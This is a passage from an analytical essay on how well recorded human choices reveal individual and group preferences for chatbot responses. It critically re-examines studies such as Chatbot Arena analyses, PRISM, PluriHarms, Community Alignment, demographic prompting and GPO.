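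However, each user cast very few votes. The average user made 59 queries, and each vote involves two models, so each of the 20 models appears about six times per user. A win rate from six evenly matched contests has a standard error of 20 percentage points, or about 140 Elo points, which is larger than the typical difference between the models. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which covers most of the same period, overall ratings range from 826 for LLaMA-13B to 1227 for GPT-4, with a standard deviation of about 110.

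Suppose all 115 users had exactly the same preferences. Their measured rankings would still differ from the overall ranking because of the error. The expected correlation is roughly the true spread divided by the total spread, error included:

110 / √(110² + 140²) ≈ 0.6

For someone with 25 votes, the error grows to about 220 points and the expected correlation falls to 0.45. Most users were probably closer to 25 votes than the average suggests, because a few very active users raise it (the most active made 380 queries). Both expected correlations are somewhat too high, because the calculation treats every contest as evenly matched and the opponent's strength as already known. The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 is therefore about what we'd expect if users agreed completely.

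The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain, but differences in taste are an unlikely reason. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so the drop in correlation from 0.43 with Elo to 0.04 with Bradley-Terry must come from the methods. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away, but unstable Bradley-Terry estimates seem a more likely cause. If a user prefers a model in all three of its comparisons, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is infinite, whereas each vote can raise an Elo rating by only a limited amount. Even so, 0.04 is low enough that the calculation deserves checking.

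The claim is also implausible because the models differed so much in quality. The data come from April to June 2023, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), when the public could compare GPT-4 with models that often answered poorly. GPT-4's lead of 401 Elo points over LLaMA-13B implies a win rate of about 91%. If over half of users really ranked models in an order unrelated to the overall one, those users would favour LLaMA-13B about as often as GPT-4. GPT-4's overall win rate could then hardly exceed 75%, unless these 115 people were very unlike the other 13,000.

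Gârbacea and colleagues calculated a confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.48 for the average Elo correlation by resampling the correlations of the 115 users. This interval measures uncertainty in the average, but not how much of the average's shortfall from 1 is due to error in each user's ranking.

A split-half test would separate the two explanations. The researcher divides each user's votes into two random halves, ranks the models on each half, and correlates the two rankings. The researcher can then estimate how reliable the user's full ranking is, and correct its correlation with the overall ranking for unreliability. If the halves correlated at 0.1, the corrected correlation would be about 1, meaning that users agree and their rankings are noisy. If the halves correlated at 0.6, the corrected correlation would be only 0.5, and most of the disagreement would be real. Gârbacea and colleagues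 report no such test.

One could also simulate users with identical preferences, give each as many votes on the same pairs as a real user, and measure the resulting correlations. This may be the better check, because a split-half correlation based on about three appearances per model would be very uncertain. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with their PRISM weights. The weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, but their simulations produced correlations almost as low even when users had lasting differences of the estimated size. A low split-half correlation would show that a user's ranking is unreliable, but the user could still have preferences of their own.

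The study does have one result that noise alone shouldn't produce. A neural network that used the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted the user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than assuming the average ratings, and Bradley-Terry ratings with 12% less. But the test had only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen the network's design by its performance on those same users, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users. Even a reliable result wouldn't show whether users with different prompts have different tastes or just need different things.

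### What people disagree about

Another way to study disagreement is to show several people the same pairs of responses and look at the pairs they disagree on. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed two datasets in which paid annotators compared responses to prompts that mostly came from real users. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

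These percentages aren't evidence of lasting differences between people, because four people with identical utilities, who each pick the better response 73% of the time, would all make the same choice on only 29% of pairs. The study does add a description of the responses that people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues read through examples and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

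| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity, or how much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
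| Refusals | Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause in both datasets. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response used 356 words to list factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Unclear prompts are another common cause. One user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database). In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. An annotator's choice between them may depend more on a guess about what the user wanted than on the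 annotator's own taste.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but their method can't establish it, because they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. When two responses differ greatly in length, length is the obvious explanation for a split vote, even if one annotator was careless. The researchers' labels also agreed only moderately (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement).

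Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, inferred users' preferences from ordinary conversations rather than votes. They had a language model read the chat histories of 5,000 users in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and summarise what each user seemed to want. About 50% seemed to prefer expansive responses and 36% concise ones, while 60% seemed to want expert-level answers and 24% answers a beginner could follow. Users were less divided on tone, where 85% seemed to prefer a serious one and 5% a casual one, and on structure, where 77% seemed to prefer a clear one and 9% a more free-form one. On each of these four features, between 11% and 16% of users showed no clear preference.

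The 36% who want concise responses are four times the 9% whom Fradkin and colleagues estimate prefer shorter ones, but the two figures measure different things. A language model inferred the 36% from what WildChat users typed, while the 9% is estimated from Arena users' votes between two finished responses, with accuracy and formatting held constant. Someone who often asks for summaries may seem to like brevity, yet vote for the longer of two summaries whenever shown both.

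## How far do recorded choices show what people prefer?

A recorded choice can mislead in two ways. The person may have had no settled preference and might choose differently next time. Or the responses may have been too similar for any choice between them to reveal the preferences the person does have.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers have worked for years on combining people's judgments but have done very little to check whether those judgments are preferences. Survey researchers have known of the problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They had no real opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

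Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types, each with its own test and treatment.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to give an answer | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask for the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
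| Measurement artefact | A careless reading or a misunderstood task | Change the order of the responses, and look for illogical ratings | Fix the task or screen the people |
| Genuine preference | A lasting taste or value | Check that the answer survives the other tests and fits the person's related answers | Use it for training |

These tests can't detect when people understand the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may still answer consistently every time. This is a bigger problem when people rate helpfulness or harm than when they choose the response they would rather get.

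Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice, and called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified these 44 by hand as 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), 4 artefacts (9%) and 1 genuine preference that had not yet settled (2%).

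One participant, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In a case they called an artefact, the model had only repeated the prompt, and the participant scored it 47 one time and 1 the other.

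The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the answers that had already failed the test, not of all PRISM ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that repeated scores across PRISM as a whole typically differed by only a point. The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers called an inconsistency a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any preference a person might hold about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in that category.

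Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. In one case, a participant thanked the model for its advice and got the same reply about investing both times, which would hardly ever happen in two separate conversations. But after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants compared answers sampled from a single model, and two of these could be identical. Someone who scored two identical answers 100 and 50 on the same screen may just have been picking one of them.

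Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs. Most of these are probably different answers to the same prompt, since four answers to an opening prompt make six pairs, or roughly 50,000 over all the conversations. Anyone with a preference would rate different answers differently, so different ratings within these pairs don't by themselves show inconsistency.

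Ghafouri and colleagues took their second dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In a pair that asked for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, one person rated one request 100 and the other 0.

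We can't tell how much of this the wording caused, because people might also have changed their ratings if they had seen an identical prompt twice. In addition, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. The version that mentions ignoring alarms averaged 80, while the version about getting the most power out of the reactor averaged 65, so many people may have seen a real difference.

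### Does removing inconsistent people change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent people from the PluriHarms data flips the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance of as many of that person's ratings drawn at random)

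They read a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous. One person rates all five 90, which gives a ratio of 0. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of danger, and would give the same ratings next week. If this second person's other ratings are equally spread out, their ratio is 1, and they count as inconsistent even though they distinguished between the prompts more carefully. Such cases are likely in this dataset, because Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and picked prompts from across that range.

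This could also explain why people with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But someone who rates everything to do with self-harm as dangerous would have a low ratio and a high average harm rating without being any more consistent over time.

The 18.6% appears to be the sum of two results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew the panels only from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew them only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing the inconsistent people. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average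 by only about 6.6 points.

Even the 11.3% is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of their prompts in the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in the panel can reverse the majority verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would change if they split the people at random.

### Is a weak preference good enough?

People's choices may be useful even when they are inconsistent. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time could be said to have a weak preference for A, of about 1.1 logits, which is the kind of preference the Bradley-Terry model is designed to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, where people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different occasions. But they object that the Bradley-Terry model can't separate these preferences from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on things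 a language model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

Non-attitudes do limited damage to a pooled reward model. If 20% of votes are coin flips and the rest favour A 75% of the time, A still wins 70% of all votes, though its estimated lead falls from 1.1 logits to 0.85. Order effects can be worse, because collecting more votes doesn't remove them. If people tend to pick the response on the left and one model's responses always appear there, that model gets an undeserved advantage. Showing the responses in random order solves this problem, but wording effects have no equally simple remedy.

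Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how random errors in training data affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of the training pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered a small model's predictive accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses, while halving the gap for a larger model took 33%. This fits the calculation above, in which random votes shrink the estimated lead long before they change which response is ahead.

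Wu also found that reversing the choices in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps erased almost everything the models had learned, and warned that people are least reliable on these close calls. But this test reversed every close call, whereas people with no preference would reverse only about half.

The reply is much weaker for personalised models, which have to learn from a few choices by each person. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 75% chance of choosing a type A response over a type B one, and each votes on four such pairs. By chance, about 316 will choose A every time, 211 will split their votes evenly, and 51 will choose B at least three times. A system that treated these votes as true preferences would give the 51 the type of response they like less.

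Ghafouri and colleagues also consider whether inattention explains their findings. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompt. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies, although someone can pass an attention check and still skim a dull greeting.

Wu's experiment with 50 people suggests that people remember little about many of their choices. Participants picked the better of two responses, then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which was factually wrong, as "specific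 and accurate".

This is a good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices, but it is weaker evidence about the choices themselves. Participants saw only one response then, and might well have chosen as before if shown both again. It also takes some confidence to tell a researcher that the page is wrong, and 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

### Asking people to choose again

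*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. One response in each pair used stored information about the participant, and the other didn't. Participants could rate one response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They preferred it again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, compared with 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

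We can use these rates to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. Suppose a person picks their favoured response with probability p on each occasion. The two sessions agree if the person picks the favourite both times, with probability p², or the other response both times, with probability (1 − p)². Therefore

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

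p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If a person independently picks their favourite response with probability p each time, two of their choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73.9% therefore gives a p of about 0.85. This is also the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, because the best possible predictor always predicts the favourite. It is higher than the agreement rate because a retest compares two noisy choices, while a perfect predictor has no noise.

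| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Noise ceiling if p is the same for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The most important assumption is that p is the same for every pair. If p varies, the true ceiling is lower. In the extreme case, people would always make the same choice on 48% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 52%. They would then agree with themselves 74% of the time (48% plus half of 52%), and a perfect predictor would be right equally often. So for strong preferences, an agreement of 73.9% implies a ceiling between 74% and 85%.

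The formula also assumes that the two sessions are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes the ceiling look too high. The ceiling looks too low if people's preferences really change within three days, or if people prefer one response at first and later call the two about the same, since the researchers count only a repeated preference as agreement.

The sample is very small. With 34 matches in 46 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 60% to 84%, which corresponds to a ceiling between 72% and 91% even if p never varies. For slight preferences, the interval includes 50%, so those choices could be random. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. These intervals understate the uncertainty because all the comparisons come from ten people.

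The choice of formula matters for judging a reward model. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it had not been trained on, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% agreement. That leaves almost nothing to gain if the ceiling is near 74%, but about 12 points if it is near 85%, though some of that gain may come from judging responses better rather than knowing the user better. Neither figure applies to other datasets, because the researchers picked pairs in which the stored information made a large difference. Most people would be far more consistent when choosing between a good answer and a useless one.

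In the retest, participants didn't repeat their own earlier choices in 32% of comparisons, so on such pairs, only a disagreement rate above 32% between people would be evidence that their preferences differ.

### When the responses are too similar

People can't express even firm preferences if the available responses don't differ in the relevant way. In a model like Fradkin and colleagues', a feature that two responses have to the same degree doesn't affect anyone's choice between them, however much users differ in the weight they give it.

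Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a response that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model only writes secular responses, both groups may vote the same way, and no amount of such data will reveal that their preferences differ.

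To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with a wedding toast, and showed each participant a random 20. Participants chose among four responses to each prompt. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. The other three came from the same model, and the researchers selected them to represent two opposing values and a balance between them.

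Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity and participation). A participant scored 0 for choosing a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one, and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one. The researchers then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

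In every country, the averages clustered around the balanced position but spread widely to both sides. The five distributions looked much alike, so on everyday prompts these values varied within countries much more than between them. The researchers suggest that the prompts were not political enough to reveal the national differences found in the World Values Survey, which includes questions on subjects such as God and abortion.

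They then had 21 language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models, answer the same prompts. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more traditional or more secular-rational than the balanced response, and did the same for survival and self-expression. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

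The 41% probably exaggerates how poorly the models suited people, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers left these choices out because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive, so including it gave people two options on that side and only one on the other. But this also removed the cases in which people liked a typical model answer best. Including them shifts scores towards self-expression, though many people in each country still score on the survival side.

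Each score is also based on very few choices. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions. Without the default answers, a typical American had five or six usable choices, or fewer than three per dimension. Someone with no preferences who picked at random among the remaining three responses, three times per dimension, would score at or above the midpoint 63% of the time on one dimension and 40% of the time on both. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint, a population of such people would give almost the same result as the survey. People surely differ in these values, but the 41% doesn't measure how much.

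### Asking one model for varied responses

The evidence that the models wrote alike is stronger, because it comes from 20 answers by each model to every prompt. Researchers usually collect several responses by sampling, which means running the same prompt repeatedly and letting chance vary the wording. On average, a set of four sampled responses included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time, and at least one with survival values 30% of the time. Changing the amount of randomness didn't reliably help.

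If the four responses are independent, 15% means about 4% of individual responses are traditional. A researcher would then need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. The real number would be higher, because some prompts produce traditional responses much less often than others.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues reached the same 60% with four responses by asking the model to write them all at once and make them "represent diverse values". The request didn't mention traditional or survival values, but the share of sets with a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

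When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, four responses sampled separately from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked in some way what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity. A user's choice among these reveals something about their attitude to work, unlike a choice among the first four.

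The researchers next tested whether more varied responses help a model learn a preference. They used opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of responses: four sampled from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and four that Llama wrote in a single output. GPT-4o then played a user with a single value, such as tradition, and chose the response in each set that best expressed it. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with several methods.

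The table shows win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimization. Each win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did. A rate of 50% means that training had no effect.

| Value to learn | Sampled from one model | Sampled from 21 models | Written at once by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
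| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Varied responses from one model therefore taught these values much better than ordinary responses from 21 models in almost every test. But when the researchers merely showed the smaller Llama model ten examples of choices that favoured survival values, its win rate was 43% with the varied responses and 49% with the original PRISM ones.

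GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can learn a real person's preferences. But it does isolate the effect of the responses. GPT-4o applied the same standard throughout, so a shifting standard can't explain why training worked so much better on one set of responses than on another.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, a person chose among four responses. In the first turn of a conversation, one was a default Llama answer and the other three were deliberately varied. In later turns, all four were varied.

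The typical participant completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, versus 6 and 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to estimate individual preferences. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices among the same responses. Participants explained 44% of their choices, though Wu's experiment is a reason to treat such explanations with care.

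The participants were not representative of their countries. They needed some English to follow the instructions, most had a university education, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

### Errors in opposite directions

Unstable choices make users' preferences seem more varied than they are, at least when researchers compare raw votes, ratings or personal rankings, because chance differences between people look like differences in taste. In a choice model such as Fradkin and colleagues', unstable choices can instead make users seem more alike. Such a model measures utility relative to random variation, so careless clicking shrinks all the estimated utilities, including the differences between users.

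When responses are too similar, users with different tastes have no chance to choose differently, so their preferences look more alike than they are, whichever method researchers use. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel out the first. The two need separate fixes, more votes for the first and more varied responses for the second. In Community Alignment, ten people's choices on one prompt can show how much they disagree, but researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out how much of that disagreement lasts.

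## How well does a person's group predict what they will prefer?

Suppose 55% of one group choose the more formal of two answers, compared with 45% of another group of the same size. With 10,000 people in each group, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their choice. The best strategy is to predict the more formal answer for everyone in the first group and the less formal one for everyone in the second, which is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing the group.

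As with individual users, knowing a person's group doesn't improve accuracy if both groups usually prefer the same answer, for example if 70% of one group and 60% of the other prefer it. If the two groups are the same size, the gain in accuracy is at most half the gap between them. The widest gap that Ali and colleagues found was 13 points, between older and younger people's helpfulness ratings, so knowing a person's age group could improve accuracy by at most 6.5 points.

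Individuals can be predictable even when their group predicts their choices poorly. If a group chooses the formal answer 55% of the time overall, each member might be nearly indifferent and choose it 55% of the time, or 55% of members might always choose it while the rest never do. Predicting from the group alone is 55% accurate in both cases, but in the second, one past choice from each person would be enough to predict their other choices with 100% accuracy.

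### Telling a language model who the user is

The simplest way to use group membership is demographic prompting. A developer writes details such as the user's age, gender and country into a language model's instructions and asks it which of two responses this person would prefer. The model has no data on the group's choices, so it can only draw on associations from its general training.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 378 PRISM participants. It selected hard cases, where the prompt left room for personal taste and five language models disagreed about which response was better. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same benchmark and also tried OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM.

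| Year of test | Model | Accuracy without user information | Accuracy with demographics | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | 51.7% | 55.0% | +3.3 |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 54.1% | +1.3 |
| 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 53.9% | −0.5 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 53.0% | +0.9 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 54.2% | +0.2 |
| 2026 | o3 | 62.4% | 63.3% | +0.9 |

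Only the 3.3-point gain is clearly larger than the margin of error, and that model had barely beaten guessing to begin with. The table as a whole seems to show a gain of about 1 point. The much weaker Llama models gained at least as much on average as o3 did, though all these models are now old and a stronger one might get more out of the same profile.

Other information helped more than demographics. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed the two Llama models a user's earlier choices, accuracy rose by 4.2 and 3.1 points. Giving o3 the user's own description of how they wanted an AI to respond added 1.8 points, twice as much as demographics did. A pooled reward model trained on other PRISM choices was right 63% of the time on the benchmark, so learning what PRISM participants like in general helped far more than knowing each person's demographics.

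*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested demographic prompting in live conversations with 530 returning PRISM participants. Some talked to a model that had only their demographics, and others to a model that also had a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings. The results barely differed, so in this case richer information in the prompt didn't help either. Participants also said they would rather have a system ask for their preferences than infer them from their demographics.

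### One identity, many cues

Demographic prompting assumes that a model has a consistent representation of what, say, older women prefer. If it does, its responses should change in much the same way regardless of which cue indicates that the user is an older woman.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights to measure how cues to a user's race or gender shifted a model's answers, compared with the same requests without a cue. The cues were a first name, an earlier chat or a direct statement, and for race also dialect. The type of cue affected the answers more than the identity it signalled. Under the same cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98, while the shifts for users of the same race under different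 cues correlated at only 0.66.

Even the direction of the gap between groups depended on the cue. In 8 of 9 combinations of task and model, one cue led to clearly higher salaries or more "yes" answers for Black users than for White users, while another led to the opposite. A researcher who tested only one cue would have gotten a result that contradicted the results from most cues 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

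Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues on seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These are far higher than the correlations Tonneau and colleagues found, but they are between the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that the cues caused. Whether Weeber and colleagues found differences between groups depended heavily on the cue. Of 24 combinations of task and attribute, 1 showed significant differences when the system's instructions gave the user's name, 9 when the model saw a real person's earlier chat, and 20 when users stated their identity themselves.

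This is partly because models rarely detect identity from indirect cues. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, about 10% of the time from dialect, and less than 2% of the time from an earlier chat. Cues also change the prompt in other ways. For example, dialect alters its grammar, and an earlier chat makes it longer and may introduce a new topic. The prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model.

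When demographic prompting changes a model's output, the change may come from the wording of the cue and have nothing to do with what the group prefers, which weakens the case for the method. A benefit measured with one cue may also disappear with another, so a test that uses a written profile is a poor guide to how well the method will work in a product that has only names and past chats.

The two studies don't rule out demographic prompting altogether. Most of their questions had answers that shouldn't depend on race or gender, so there was little real group preference for a model to predict. Neither study measured which answers people liked. A developer could avoid much of the problem by always using the same written profile and checking the results against the group's actual choices. But written profiles still produced little gain in the PRISM tests.

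### Training a model on demographics

Demographic prompting might fail only because the models never learned how groups differ. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training solves this. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict how individuals rated texts. Their five datasets contain about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people, all in the US.

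| What people rated | Texts | People | Ratings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails | 3,718 | 506 | 50 |
| Safety of conversations with an AI | 350 | 104 | about 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both. The performance measure was macro-averaged F1, which gives every rating category equal weight, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most common rating.

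For users in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little on all five tasks, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. Neither helped for users who were not in the training data. An ID number can't help if the model wasn't trained on it, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

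Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using demographics as a stand-in for each rater's ID number. In the intimacy data, for example, only one rater was a Pacific Islander man in his late forties with no education beyond high school, so his profile identified him. To test this, they compared raters and found that demographics improved predictions for those with unique profiles but made no consistent difference for those with common ones.

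The result might partly reflect small samples. In the test on unseen users, the safety model was trained on only 86 people, very few for learning how four attributes affect ratings. But the sentiment model was trained on 1,036 and did no better. The datasets can't show whether nationality would help. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which, by contrast, demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse.

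The large gain from ID numbers probably overstates how much personal information would help with chatbot responses, because people rated texts one at a time. If someone rates nearly everything 4 out of 5, a model given their ID number can easily predict their ratings, but that habit doesn't help it predict which of two responses they will choose. The model was also trained on around 30 ratings from each person, and over 200 in the safety data. In PRISM, where people typically had six conversations, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11.

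### Learning a group's preferences from a few examples

A system can predict a group's preferences from how some of its members have already answered, instead of from the group's label. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) does this with GPO, a small module that works alongside a language model. The language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers. The module takes several of these lists, along with the group's preference score for each, and predicts the group's scores for new answers.

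To train the module, the researchers repeatedly picked a group, split its data at random into examples and test items, and adjusted the module to predict the test items from the examples. The module learns a general way to infer preferences from examples, so it can make predictions for a group it has never seen from 15 or 20 examples, without further training. A separate reward model trained on so few examples did poorly, probably because it fitted them too closely.

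Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on multiple-choice opinion surveys of 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. They compared the predicted and actual distributions of each group's answers, and GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method for the US groups and 8.4% higher for the countries.

Predicting a group's distribution of answers is a different task from predicting one person's choice. A module that correctly predicts a 55–45 split gets a perfect score on the first task and 55% on the second. GPO can also treat each person as a group of one, and in the survey data it predicted individuals' answers better than the alternatives did. It did less well on choices between chatbot responses. On the PRISM benchmark, Ryan and colleagues measured its accuracy at 55 to 56%, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues at 57 to 59%. Pooled reward models scored 62 to 64%, though they had more training data.

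### Inferring user types from choices

Age, gender and country may simply be the wrong way to divide people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, look for user types in the choices themselves. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, assumes that there are K types and trains a separate language model for each. It doesn't know who belongs to which type, so it alternates between two steps:

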